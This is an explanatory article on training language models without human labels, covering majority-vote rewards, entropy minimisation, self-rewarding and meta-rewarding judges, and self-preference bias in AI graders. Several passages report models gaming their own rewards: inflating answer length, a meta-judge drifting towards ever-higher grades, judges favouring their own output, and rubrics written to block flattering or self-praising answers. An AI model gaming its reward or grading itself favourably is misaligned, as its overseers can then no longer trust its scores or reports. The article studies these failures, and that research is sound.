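# Self-judging and entropy minimisation in language model self-improvement, and their overconfidence and cost

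## Training a language model without human labels

In research on large language models, self-improvement means training a model on answers it has written and scored itself, without a human grader or an answer key. For a sum, a program can get a usable score by sampling several answers and finding the most common result. This doesn't work for a translation or a summary, so researchers have mostly used either self-judging, in which the model grades its own answers, or entropy minimisation, which rewards the answers in which the model is most confident. Both methods have raised scores on some tasks and ruined models on others.

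Training a language model without human labels is attractive because it costs less. After its initial training on web text, a model is normally trained further using expert solutions, human comparisons between answers, or purpose-built checking programs. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that all of these require human effort. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) raises the longer-term worry that once models match or pass human experts in a specialised field, reliable labels become hard to get at any price.

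### Sampling, scoring and training in a loop

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The usual notation for this distribution is $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

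$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so a prompt always gets the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt yields different answers. A low setting of the sampling temperature keeps the draws close to the most likely tokens, and raising it makes the answers more varied. Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ so that some answers become more probable and others less.

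In the self-improvement loop, the model samples several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule rates them, a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable, and the updated model repeats the process on the next batch of prompts. Each complete answer sampled during training is called a rollout, and the label that the scoring rule produces in place of a human label is called a pseudo-label. The second term comes from image and text classification, where *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) took the class with the highest predicted probability for each unlabelled example and trained on it as if it were true. This is risky because the training algorithm treats wrong pseudo-labels exactly as it treats right ones.

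Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, tested an early version on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They sampled 32 worked solutions per question, found the most common final answer, and trained the model on every solution that reached it. In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses and tips 20% of the total. Two of three sampled solutions give $108. The third omits the appetiser and gives $96, so the method excludes it from the training data without being given the correct total. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with both scores based on the most common of several sampled answers. All the training data came from the original model, whereas later methods sample new solutions from the updated model as training proceeds.

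### Why voting works for a sum

Majority voting began as a way to answer questions and involved no training. If a model attempts the same sum eight times, getting 42 five times and 36, 40 and 48 once each, the vote returns 42. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesised that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many answers. With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

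Majority voting can work even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right in only 30% of its attempts. If its wrong answers scatter over many values, the correct answer still gets the most votes. If they cluster on one value, the correct answer loses, and more sampling makes that loss more certain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for questions with two possible answers. If each rollout is right with probability $1/2 + \gamma$, where $\gamma > 0$, the vote over $m$ rollouts is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. If each is right with probability $1/2 - \gamma$, the vote is wrong with probability at least $1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. With 65 rollouts, the vote is therefore wrong at most about 0.6% of the time for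 a model that is right 70% of the time, and at least 99.4% of the time for a model that is right 30% of the time. In both cases the winning answer typically takes about 70% of the rollouts, so the size of the majority does not indicate whether it is right.

### How a score changes the model

A score on its own makes a dangerous target, because a model may drift towards outputs that score well and are worth little. Most training methods therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model as it stood before training. They maximise

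$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the model in training. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model puts probability on answers that the reference model made unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. How much it holds depends on the choice of reference. In their 2026 work on vote reliability, Wang and colleagues use the model from the previous step, so the penalty limits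 the length of each step and leaves the total distance open.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, learns from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. It starts from the fact that the penalised objective above has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability equals its probability under the reference model times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled to sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt the extra term cancels. The reward then needs no model of its own, and training reduces to minimising one loss. Let $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount by which an answer's log-probability has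 risen above its value under the reference model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, and pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the update. Rafailov and colleagues designed the loss for human preferences, but the formula doesn't depend on who ranked the pair. A self-improvement method can use the same loss on a rollout that ends in 42 paired with one that ends in 36.

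Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works from numerical rewards. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ rollouts, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Each update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit on the size of the change. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective, and *DeepSeekMath* gave it a coefficient of 0.04. In the sum with eight attempts, a reward of 1 for each 42 and 0 for the rest gives a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so each 42 gets an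 advantage of +0.77 and each other answer gets −1.29.

Only reward differences within the group affect the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all eight rollouts earn the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing, however many of them were wrong. If seven rollouts agree and one dissents, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the dissenter gets −2.65, even though the dissenter may be the only one with the right answer when the reward comes from a vote. This is an instance of a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to dividing by the standard deviation.

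### TTRL: majority votes as rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined voting with GRPO in *TTRL*. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. The model generates 64 rollouts for each question, and a program extracts their final answers and uses the most frequent one as the pseudo-label. Each rollout gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise, and the GRPO update uses 32 of the 64 rollouts. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes much the same loop under the name self-rewarded training.

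The gains on checkable tasks were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The initial model's voting accuracy did not limit the gains. On AMC competition problems, a smaller Qwen model's average score after training was more than 20 points above its majority-vote score before training.

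The model improved on AIME even though its first votes found the correct answer only 37% of the time. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong rollout correctly gets a reward of 0 because it differs from the pseudo-label, even though the pseudo-label is also wrong. The model's errors were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its output, and 92% of the individual rewards were correct. That figure somewhat overstates how useful the rewards were, because for a model that is right about 13% of the time, giving every rollout 0 would be correct in roughly 87% of cases and would teach the model nothing. The explanation also depends on errors being scattered. When they cluster, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the most common wrong answer is rewarded, becomes more probable, and takes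 a larger share of the next vote.

### Tasks with nothing to count

Suppose the prompt asks for a translation of the French sentence "Il pleut des cordes". Eight rollouts might include "It's pouring", "It is pouring with rain" and "It's raining hard". They could all be acceptable, but if no two are the same string, exact matching would give each one vote, even though a bilingual reader would find that they almost entirely agree. Translation and summarisation are called unverifiable tasks because a program can't check the final answer against a single correct value, as it can in a verifiable task. Wang and colleagues noted in their 2022 paper that voting applies only where answers come from a fixed set, and suggested that a measure of agreement between free texts might extend it. Jiang and colleagues later built such a measure, called semantic voting, which scores each answer by its average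 similarity in meaning to the others.

More commonly, the score has come from the model itself, as a self-evaluation signal. In self-judging, the model is prompted to grade its own answers or choose between two of them, and its judgments serve as rewards or preference pairs. Entropy minimisation instead measures confidence from the next-token probabilities, which are more concentrated when the model is more certain. Training then raises the probability of the outputs in which the model was already most confident.

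Jiang and colleagues criticise both self-judging and entropy minimisation for causing overconfidence and requiring extra computation. When the same model supplies the answer and the score, a bias that produces a poor answer can also earn that answer a high score, and training then strengthens the bias. Self-evaluation also adds inference steps to every answer it scores. Jiang and colleagues make these criticisms in support of a rival method, which is a reason to check each against other evidence.

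### Where entropy minimisation came from

He et al. trace the current confidence rewards back to work on classification, in particular Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004). Semi-supervised learning starts from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Grandvalet and Bengio trained a classifier on the labelled examples and added a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on the entropy of its predictions for the rest. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and is zero when one class has all of it. The penalty pushes the boundary between classes away from regions dense with data, which helps if the classes form separate clusters. Across 75 artificial set-ups that met this condition, the average error rate was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the same kind of classifier trained on the labelled examples alone. Older self-training,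 in which a classifier labels the examples it is sure of and learns from them, is the special case $\lambda = 1$.

Grandvalet and Bengio also tested the method on data in which the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster, which made confidence misleading. Performance did not suffer, because they tuned the weight $\lambda$ by cross-validation, testing each setting on labelled examples held back from training, and this brought the weight close to zero. A model trained without any labels cannot be tuned this way.

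*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a trained image classifier to new conditions, such as blur or noise, without using labels. It does this by minimising the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the incoming test images. For a single image, this objective has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. To prevent this, Tent optimises over whole batches and adjusts only scaling and shifting parameters, which make up less than 1% of the total. On ImageNet-C, a standard collection of corrupted photographs, its error rate was 44.0%, against 49.9% for a simpler adjustment of the network's normalisation statistics. But when a classifier trained on handwritten digits had to read photographs of house numbers, minimising entropy raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

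## Self-judging: how a model grades its own answers

A language model can grade an answer in much the same way that it writes one. The prompt contains the request, the answer and a marking scheme, and the model writes a verdict. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge, and by 2024 it was a standard way of evaluating other models. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a single model answer open-ended requests of the kind people send to a chatbot, grade its answers and train on its own grades.

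### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of human-written answers that people have also ranked. One set had 3,200 requests with highly ranked answers, and the other had 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant has rankings but no written grades, so the researchers had a fine-tuned model write the gradings and kept only those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. The model trained on both sets, M1, had therefore learned to judge partly from human preferences, although no human graded the answers it trained on later.

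Each later round starts with new requests, which a separate, fixed model writes by imitating examples. The current model samples four answers to each request and grades each answer out of five. It adds one point each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the request, answering the request's basic elements usefully, giving a direct and well-organised reply from an assistant's perspective, and showing expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words before it gives the total. Because its grades vary between samples, it grades each answer three times and averages the scores.

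The model's agreement with human rankings depended heavily on the wording of the marking scheme. A model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 ordinary examples ranked pairs of answers as humans did 65.1% of the time with the additive scheme, but only 26.6% of the time with another five-point scheme that described each grade as a separate level of quality.

The highest- and lowest-scoring answers then form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model starts the next round. M1 produced 3,964 pairs, which trained M2, and M2 produced 6,942, which trained M3. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but M1 came from ordinary supervised training, so only two rounds used the model's own scores. Both rounds also used an outside judge, Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared the latest answers with earlier ones every 200 steps to help the researchers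 decide when to stop training.

### What a grade out of five loses

Suppose a council notice states that Mill Bridge will close to vehicles from 3 to 21 March for repairs, that buses will use Station Road, and that pedestrians can still cross. The model writes four summaries and grades each three times.

| Summary | Grades | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mill Bridge shuts to vehicles from 3 to 21 March for repairs. Buses will use Station Road and pedestrians can still cross. | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
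| B. Mill Bridge shuts to vehicles from 3 to 21 March while the council carries out repairs, with buses using Station Road. | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 |
| C. Mill Bridge shuts to vehicles from 3 to 12 March for repairs. Buses will use Station Road and pedestrians can still cross. | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| D. A bridge will shut for a while in March. | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |

A and B tie for the top score, although B leaves out the pedestrians. If a coin toss picks B, the preference pair is B over D, and A and C go unused. Training on this pair teaches the model to prefer a specific summary to a vague one, a preference its grades evidently already showed. It doesn't teach the model to include the pedestrians or to avoid the wrong date in C, the mistake most likely to inconvenience someone. If all four summaries had averaged 4, the request would have provided no training signal.

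Averaging makes the scale somewhat finer. A single whole-number grade from 0 to 5 has six possible values, and the mean of three grades has sixteen. But a gap of a third of a point may come from one grade being off by a point, and DPO doesn't use the size of the gap. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 once the log-probability of the better answer has risen by 10 relative to that of the worse one. This is the same for a pair scored 4.33 and 4.00 as for a pair scored 4.33 and 2.33.

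### Gains, and longer answers

Yuan and colleagues measured progress mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended requests on which OpenAI's GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. M1 won 9.9% of these comparisons, M2 15.4% and M3 20.4%, which put M3 ahead of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard at the time. On a separate set of 256 requests, GPT-4 rated M2's answer better in 55.5% of cases and M1's in 11.7%, and rated the rest as ties. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and found the same trend.

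However, M3's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as M1's. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so length may explain part of the gain, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledged.

The model also became a better judge. On held-out Open Assistant answers, its ranking of a pair matched the human ranking 78.7% of the time for M1, 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3. Without any grading examples, the rankings matched 65.1% of the time, so examples filtered by human rankings accounted for 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained, and the two rounds of self-judging for 3.0.

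Tasks with checkable answers benefited much less. Accuracy on GSM8K word problems fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, and the score for subjects such as writing and the humanities rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to the seed requests, few of which involved reasoning, and concluded that the method mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to the weak results in mathematics by having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

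Newer models have long surpassed these scores, but later work built on the loop. Yuan and colleagues left open how many rounds the improvement would last and whether the model would learn to exploit its own grading.

### Judging the judgements

The self-rewarding loop trains the model to write better answers but never directly trains it to grade better. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was why progress levelled off, so they gave the model a third role. The model writes answers as an actor, grades them as a judge, and acts as a meta-judge by comparing two of its own gradings of the same answer and picking the more accurate one.

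In their set-up, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller Meta model that had already learned to follow instructions, wrote seven answers to each request and graded each answer eleven times. To train the judge, the method picks the answer whose eleven grades vary most. The meta-judge then compares the gradings of that answer two at a time, in both orders, because it may favour whichever it reads first. The results yield an Elo rating for each grading, as in chess: the ratings $\varepsilon$ are those that best fit the results if grading $m$ beats grading $n$ with probability

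$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}{1+e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}$$

The highest-rated and lowest-rated gradings form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on it just as it does on a pair of answers.

Wu and colleagues also changed how the method picks the preferred and rejected answers. It treats answers with scores close to the maximum as equally good and prefers the shortest. Among answers with scores close to the minimum, it rejects the longest. A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of these ranges, and the top range runs from $(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min}$ to $S_{\max}$. At $\rho = 0.4$, the value used in the final round, the cut-off for the bridge summaries would be 3.53. A, B and C would count as equally good, including the one with the wrong date, and the method would pick B because it is slightly shorter than the other two.

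Over four rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted statistically for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Fine-tuning on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples raised it to 25.5%, and ordinary self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%, so about 4 points of the gain are attributable to the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either score.

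The evidence that the judge itself improved is even weaker. Wu and colleagues took 170 pairs of answers on which GPT-4 had a stable preference and measured how often the trained judge agreed, counting ties as half. Agreement was 56.0% for the original model, 57.4% after four rounds with the meta-judge and 53.0% after four rounds without it. The last two figures differ by about eight pairs. When the judge formed the pairs itself, from what it considered the best and worst of seven answers, agreement after four rounds was 64.5% with the meta-judge and 64.4% without.

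The meta-judge also developed a bias towards higher scores. When two gradings gave different scores, it picked the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices raised the judge's average grade from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds. They describe the five-point scale as a weakness because it often produced ties, even with eleven gradings per answer, and the ties became harder to break as scores clustered near the top. Although its instructions called for whole numbers, the trained judge had started to give grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, which restored some of the ability to distinguish between answers.

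### Comparing answers in pairs

Grading one answer at a time is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the model sees two answers and picks the better one, so it doesn't need a fixed idea of what separates a 4 from a 5. However, comparing every pair can take many more judgments. Four answers need four pointwise grades but six pairwise comparisons, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. The comparisons may also contradict each other. For example, the model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

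In *SERL* (self-examining reinforcement learning), Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that pairwise verdicts are more reliable for open-ended tasks, and use them to train the model both to answer and to judge. For each request, the model samples four answers and judges every pair four times, twice in each order. To settle contradictions, the method counts wins, a rule known in voting theory as Copeland's method, and uses each answer's share of wins as its reward.

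Suppose that in the bridge example A wins all its comparisons, B loses only to A, and C beats only D. The win rates are then 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. SERL trains with a version of GRPO, which turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A and B are no longer tied, and all four summaries affect the update, including C, which has the wrong date. This ranking assumes that the model detects the wrong date when comparing C with A, which is more likely than detecting it in C alone but far from certain.

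SERL also needs protection against length bias. A comparison counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and a shorter winner earns more. Without this rule, the average summary in training passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations; with it, the average stayed around 600. The rule also discards some good verdicts. It would exclude every comparison with D, which is less than half as long as the other summaries, leaving both C and D with no wins.

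SERL gives the judge its own reward. Each verdict earns +1 if the answer it picked ranks above the one it rejected in the overall count, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if the two tie. This rewards the judge for being consistent, whether or not it is accurate. A judge that always preferred the more ornate summary would be perfectly consistent and earn the maximum reward.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, SERL raised the length-adjusted win rate of Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for the judge, the model reached only 54.5%, so training for consistency seems to help, at least over the few dozen training steps in these experiments. With GPT-4o as the evaluator and ties counted as half a win, the trained model won 62.8% of comparisons with the original on news summaries and 61.5% on story writing. It also won 86.2% of the summary comparisons against a model trained with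 RLSC, a method that rewards confidence.

Ou and colleagues report that Meta-Rewarding reached 54.7% on the same AlpacaEval test and Self-Rewarding 51.3%, slightly below the untrained model. They had removed the initial fine-tuning on human-ranked examples from both methods to keep out all external signals. The comparison is a fair test of learning without human labels, but it doesn't measure the methods as their inventors designed them. The results also suggest that much of the original improvement came from the grading examples.

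### Self-critique in released models

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used self-judging in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Kimi's website says "the model acts as its own critic" on tasks that a program can't check, such as writing a research report. K2 writes several answers to a request, then compares them in pairs against rubrics, which are written criteria for a good answer. Some rubrics are general and cover clarity, conversational flow and objectivity. Others are meant to prevent reward hacking by forbidding an answer to open with praise for the user or the question, or to explain why it is a good answer. Human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

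Kimi K2 differs from the earlier methods in how its critic learns. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning, using answers to tasks with checkable results. Keeping the critic accurate about mathematics and code is meant to make it a better judge of essays too. K2 performed well on open-ended benchmarks, but Moonshot has not isolated how much the critic or its updates contributed.

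The rubrics penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and favour a single clear answer. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may therefore overstate its certainty, particularly on ambiguous questions. This pressure towards confident answers came from criteria that people wrote, so it would have existed even with an unbiased judge.

Moonshot extended the approach in its next model, Kimi K2.5. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using generative reward models, which write an evaluation instead of only outputting a number, for chat and for agents that code, search, or produce documents or other artefacts. Moonshot used them in addition to checkable rewards and gave them several alternative rubrics, so that the model being trained could not succeed by satisfying just one. Kili Technology, a data company, reports that the V4 models from DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory,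 also use a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to check. DeepSeek (2026) released these models on 24 April. Fireworks AI, which sells training and hosting services, sees a general move away from separately trained scoring models.

### Is judging easier than answering?

All these methods assume that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. If it can't, its grades add nothing, and training on them only reshuffles its existing habits. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the assumption into a quantity that they could measure. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers that model $f$ writes, and let $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ stand for the same answers after a judge $g$ has reweighted them, for example by discarding those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is

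$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

In self-judging, the same model writes the answers ($f$) and grades them ($g$). If 60 of its 100 answers are right, and 35 of the 50 it keeps are right, accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and the gap is 10 points. If only 30 of the 50 are right, the gap is zero, however high the grades. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance from a perfect score. If the 100 answers in the first example were all to one question, its relative gap would be 10 out of a possible 40 points, or 25%.

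Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. All the tasks had checkable answers, so they could measure the gap between true accuracy before and after filtering. In mathematics, the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, had gaps of zero or below with nearly every way of judging, even though they got some answers right. In larger models, the gap was positive when the judge reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. When that verdict was a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because stronger models have fewer errors left to remove and those errors are harder to spot. When one model judged another's answers, the gap widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger writer.

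The gap depended just as much on the task. On 3,610 trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model had a gap of less than one point. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41.5% correctly and gained at most 0.3 points from judging its own answers. Song and colleagues reason that a model either knows such a fact or doesn't, and reading its own answer won't supply a missing one. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, yet on small Sudoku puzzles the Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its own solutions added 17.0 points.

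The gap also shrinks over repeated rounds of self-improvement. On GSM8K, it fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Over the same rounds, the models' answers became less varied, and the models became less likely to produce at least one right answer in a large number of attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that self-judging misses rare correct answers, so that training removes them. They also caution that a rise in accuracy after training can overstate what judging contributed, because some of the first-round rise in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models came from learning to write answers in the expected format.

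Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, qualify the result on trivia. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, but the gap between the two abilities narrowed with further training and in most cases closed. A model can therefore be better at verifying facts than recalling them, but only facts it has half learned. On real data, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash likewise verified older or less widely reported facts, such as past basketball scores, better than they recalled them. In most of these tests, the candidate answers came from outside the model, and judging those is a different task from catching one's own mistakes. After researchers retrained a model on a new answer to an old question, it also stopped producing the old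 answer but still accepted both as correct when judging.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical defence of self-rewarding, but the reward in the training procedure it describes is the log-probability that the current model assigns to an answer, not a written grade. If training hits its target exactly, an answer that was twice as likely as another before a round becomes four times as likely after it. This effect is called sharpening, and confidence rewards also produce it. The defence therefore leaves open whether a written grade contains any further information about quality.

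Direct measurements of the gap are scarcest for the tasks where self-judging would be most useful. Davidson and colleagues separate factual and computational gaps from those they call aesthetic, where quality is hard to measure objectively. Summaries and stories mostly belong in the aesthetic group, since there is no answer key for calculating $J$. Models sometimes prefer a stronger model's text to their own without being able to match it, which is some indirect evidence of a gap. But self-judging requires a finer distinction, between several answers that the same model wrote to the same request.

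## Biases in self-judging and what training does with them

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own model's text higher than other judges or humans would. Most of the evidence comes from evaluation, where a judge compares answers from different models. In self-judging, one model usually writes all the candidates, which changes which biases matter.

### Measuring self-preference

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge prefers its own answer, but this doesn't separate bias from quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers. Much of that looks deserved, because the judges as a group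 also ranked its answers first. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers ranked last overall, placed its own above only 18.8% of competing answers, so it would appear unbiased on this measure.

Ansari and colleagues therefore held each answer fixed and changed the judge. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, and there are $J$ judges, the bias of judge $j$ on that question is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

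If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is one place. The average bias was 1.22 places, out of a possible seven. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). On a sample of 100 questions judged without a marking scheme, the average was 1.26. For simulated consultations with patients, it was between 0.53 and 0.62.

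These tasks are open-ended and physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the results establish that each judge departs from the panel in its own favour, but not that the panel is right. The results also depend on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it marked the other answers even more harshly. The ranking is more relevant to self-judging because training on preference pairs uses the order of the answers.

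The same correction works for comparisons in pairs. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models. They write the average support that judge family $j$ gives to answers from family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the general strength of family $c$ and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, which mixes strength with bias. Comparing the four judges on the same family's answers gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, which is bias alone. The first calculation made Qwen look heavily biased, at 16.0 percentage points, and Yi unbiased, at −0.4. The second put both at 7.6 points. All four families had a positive bias, although no judge ever saw its own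 output, only text from its relatives.

### Errors that a program can confirm

When a program can check an answer, researchers can tell whether a judge has wrongly favoured it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned instructions such as "no commas" and the unit tests for programming problems into yes-or-no criteria. Twelve judges decided whether each answer met each criterion. For criteria that an answer had failed, the researchers measured how often each judge passed it anyway. They then divided a judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

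On the programming problems, eight of the twelve judges had ratios reliably above 1. GPT-5's was 20. That ratio reflects its strictness towards other models as much as its leniency towards itself, since a rate can't exceed 100% and GPT-5 must therefore have passed at most 5% of other models' failures. Stronger models also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands and zero in the easiest. On the simpler instruction-following tasks, only two judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

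They also tested a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, using a panel of five judges as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Two Llama judges graded their own failures more strictly than other models' failures.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that earlier studies had mistaken incompetence for self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, and will then vote for its own wrong answer fairly often by chance. To control for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the vote changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 46.8%, only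 7.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this control. More tended to remain in larger models. For Llama 3.3 70B, 23.3 of 65.4 points remained on MMLU.

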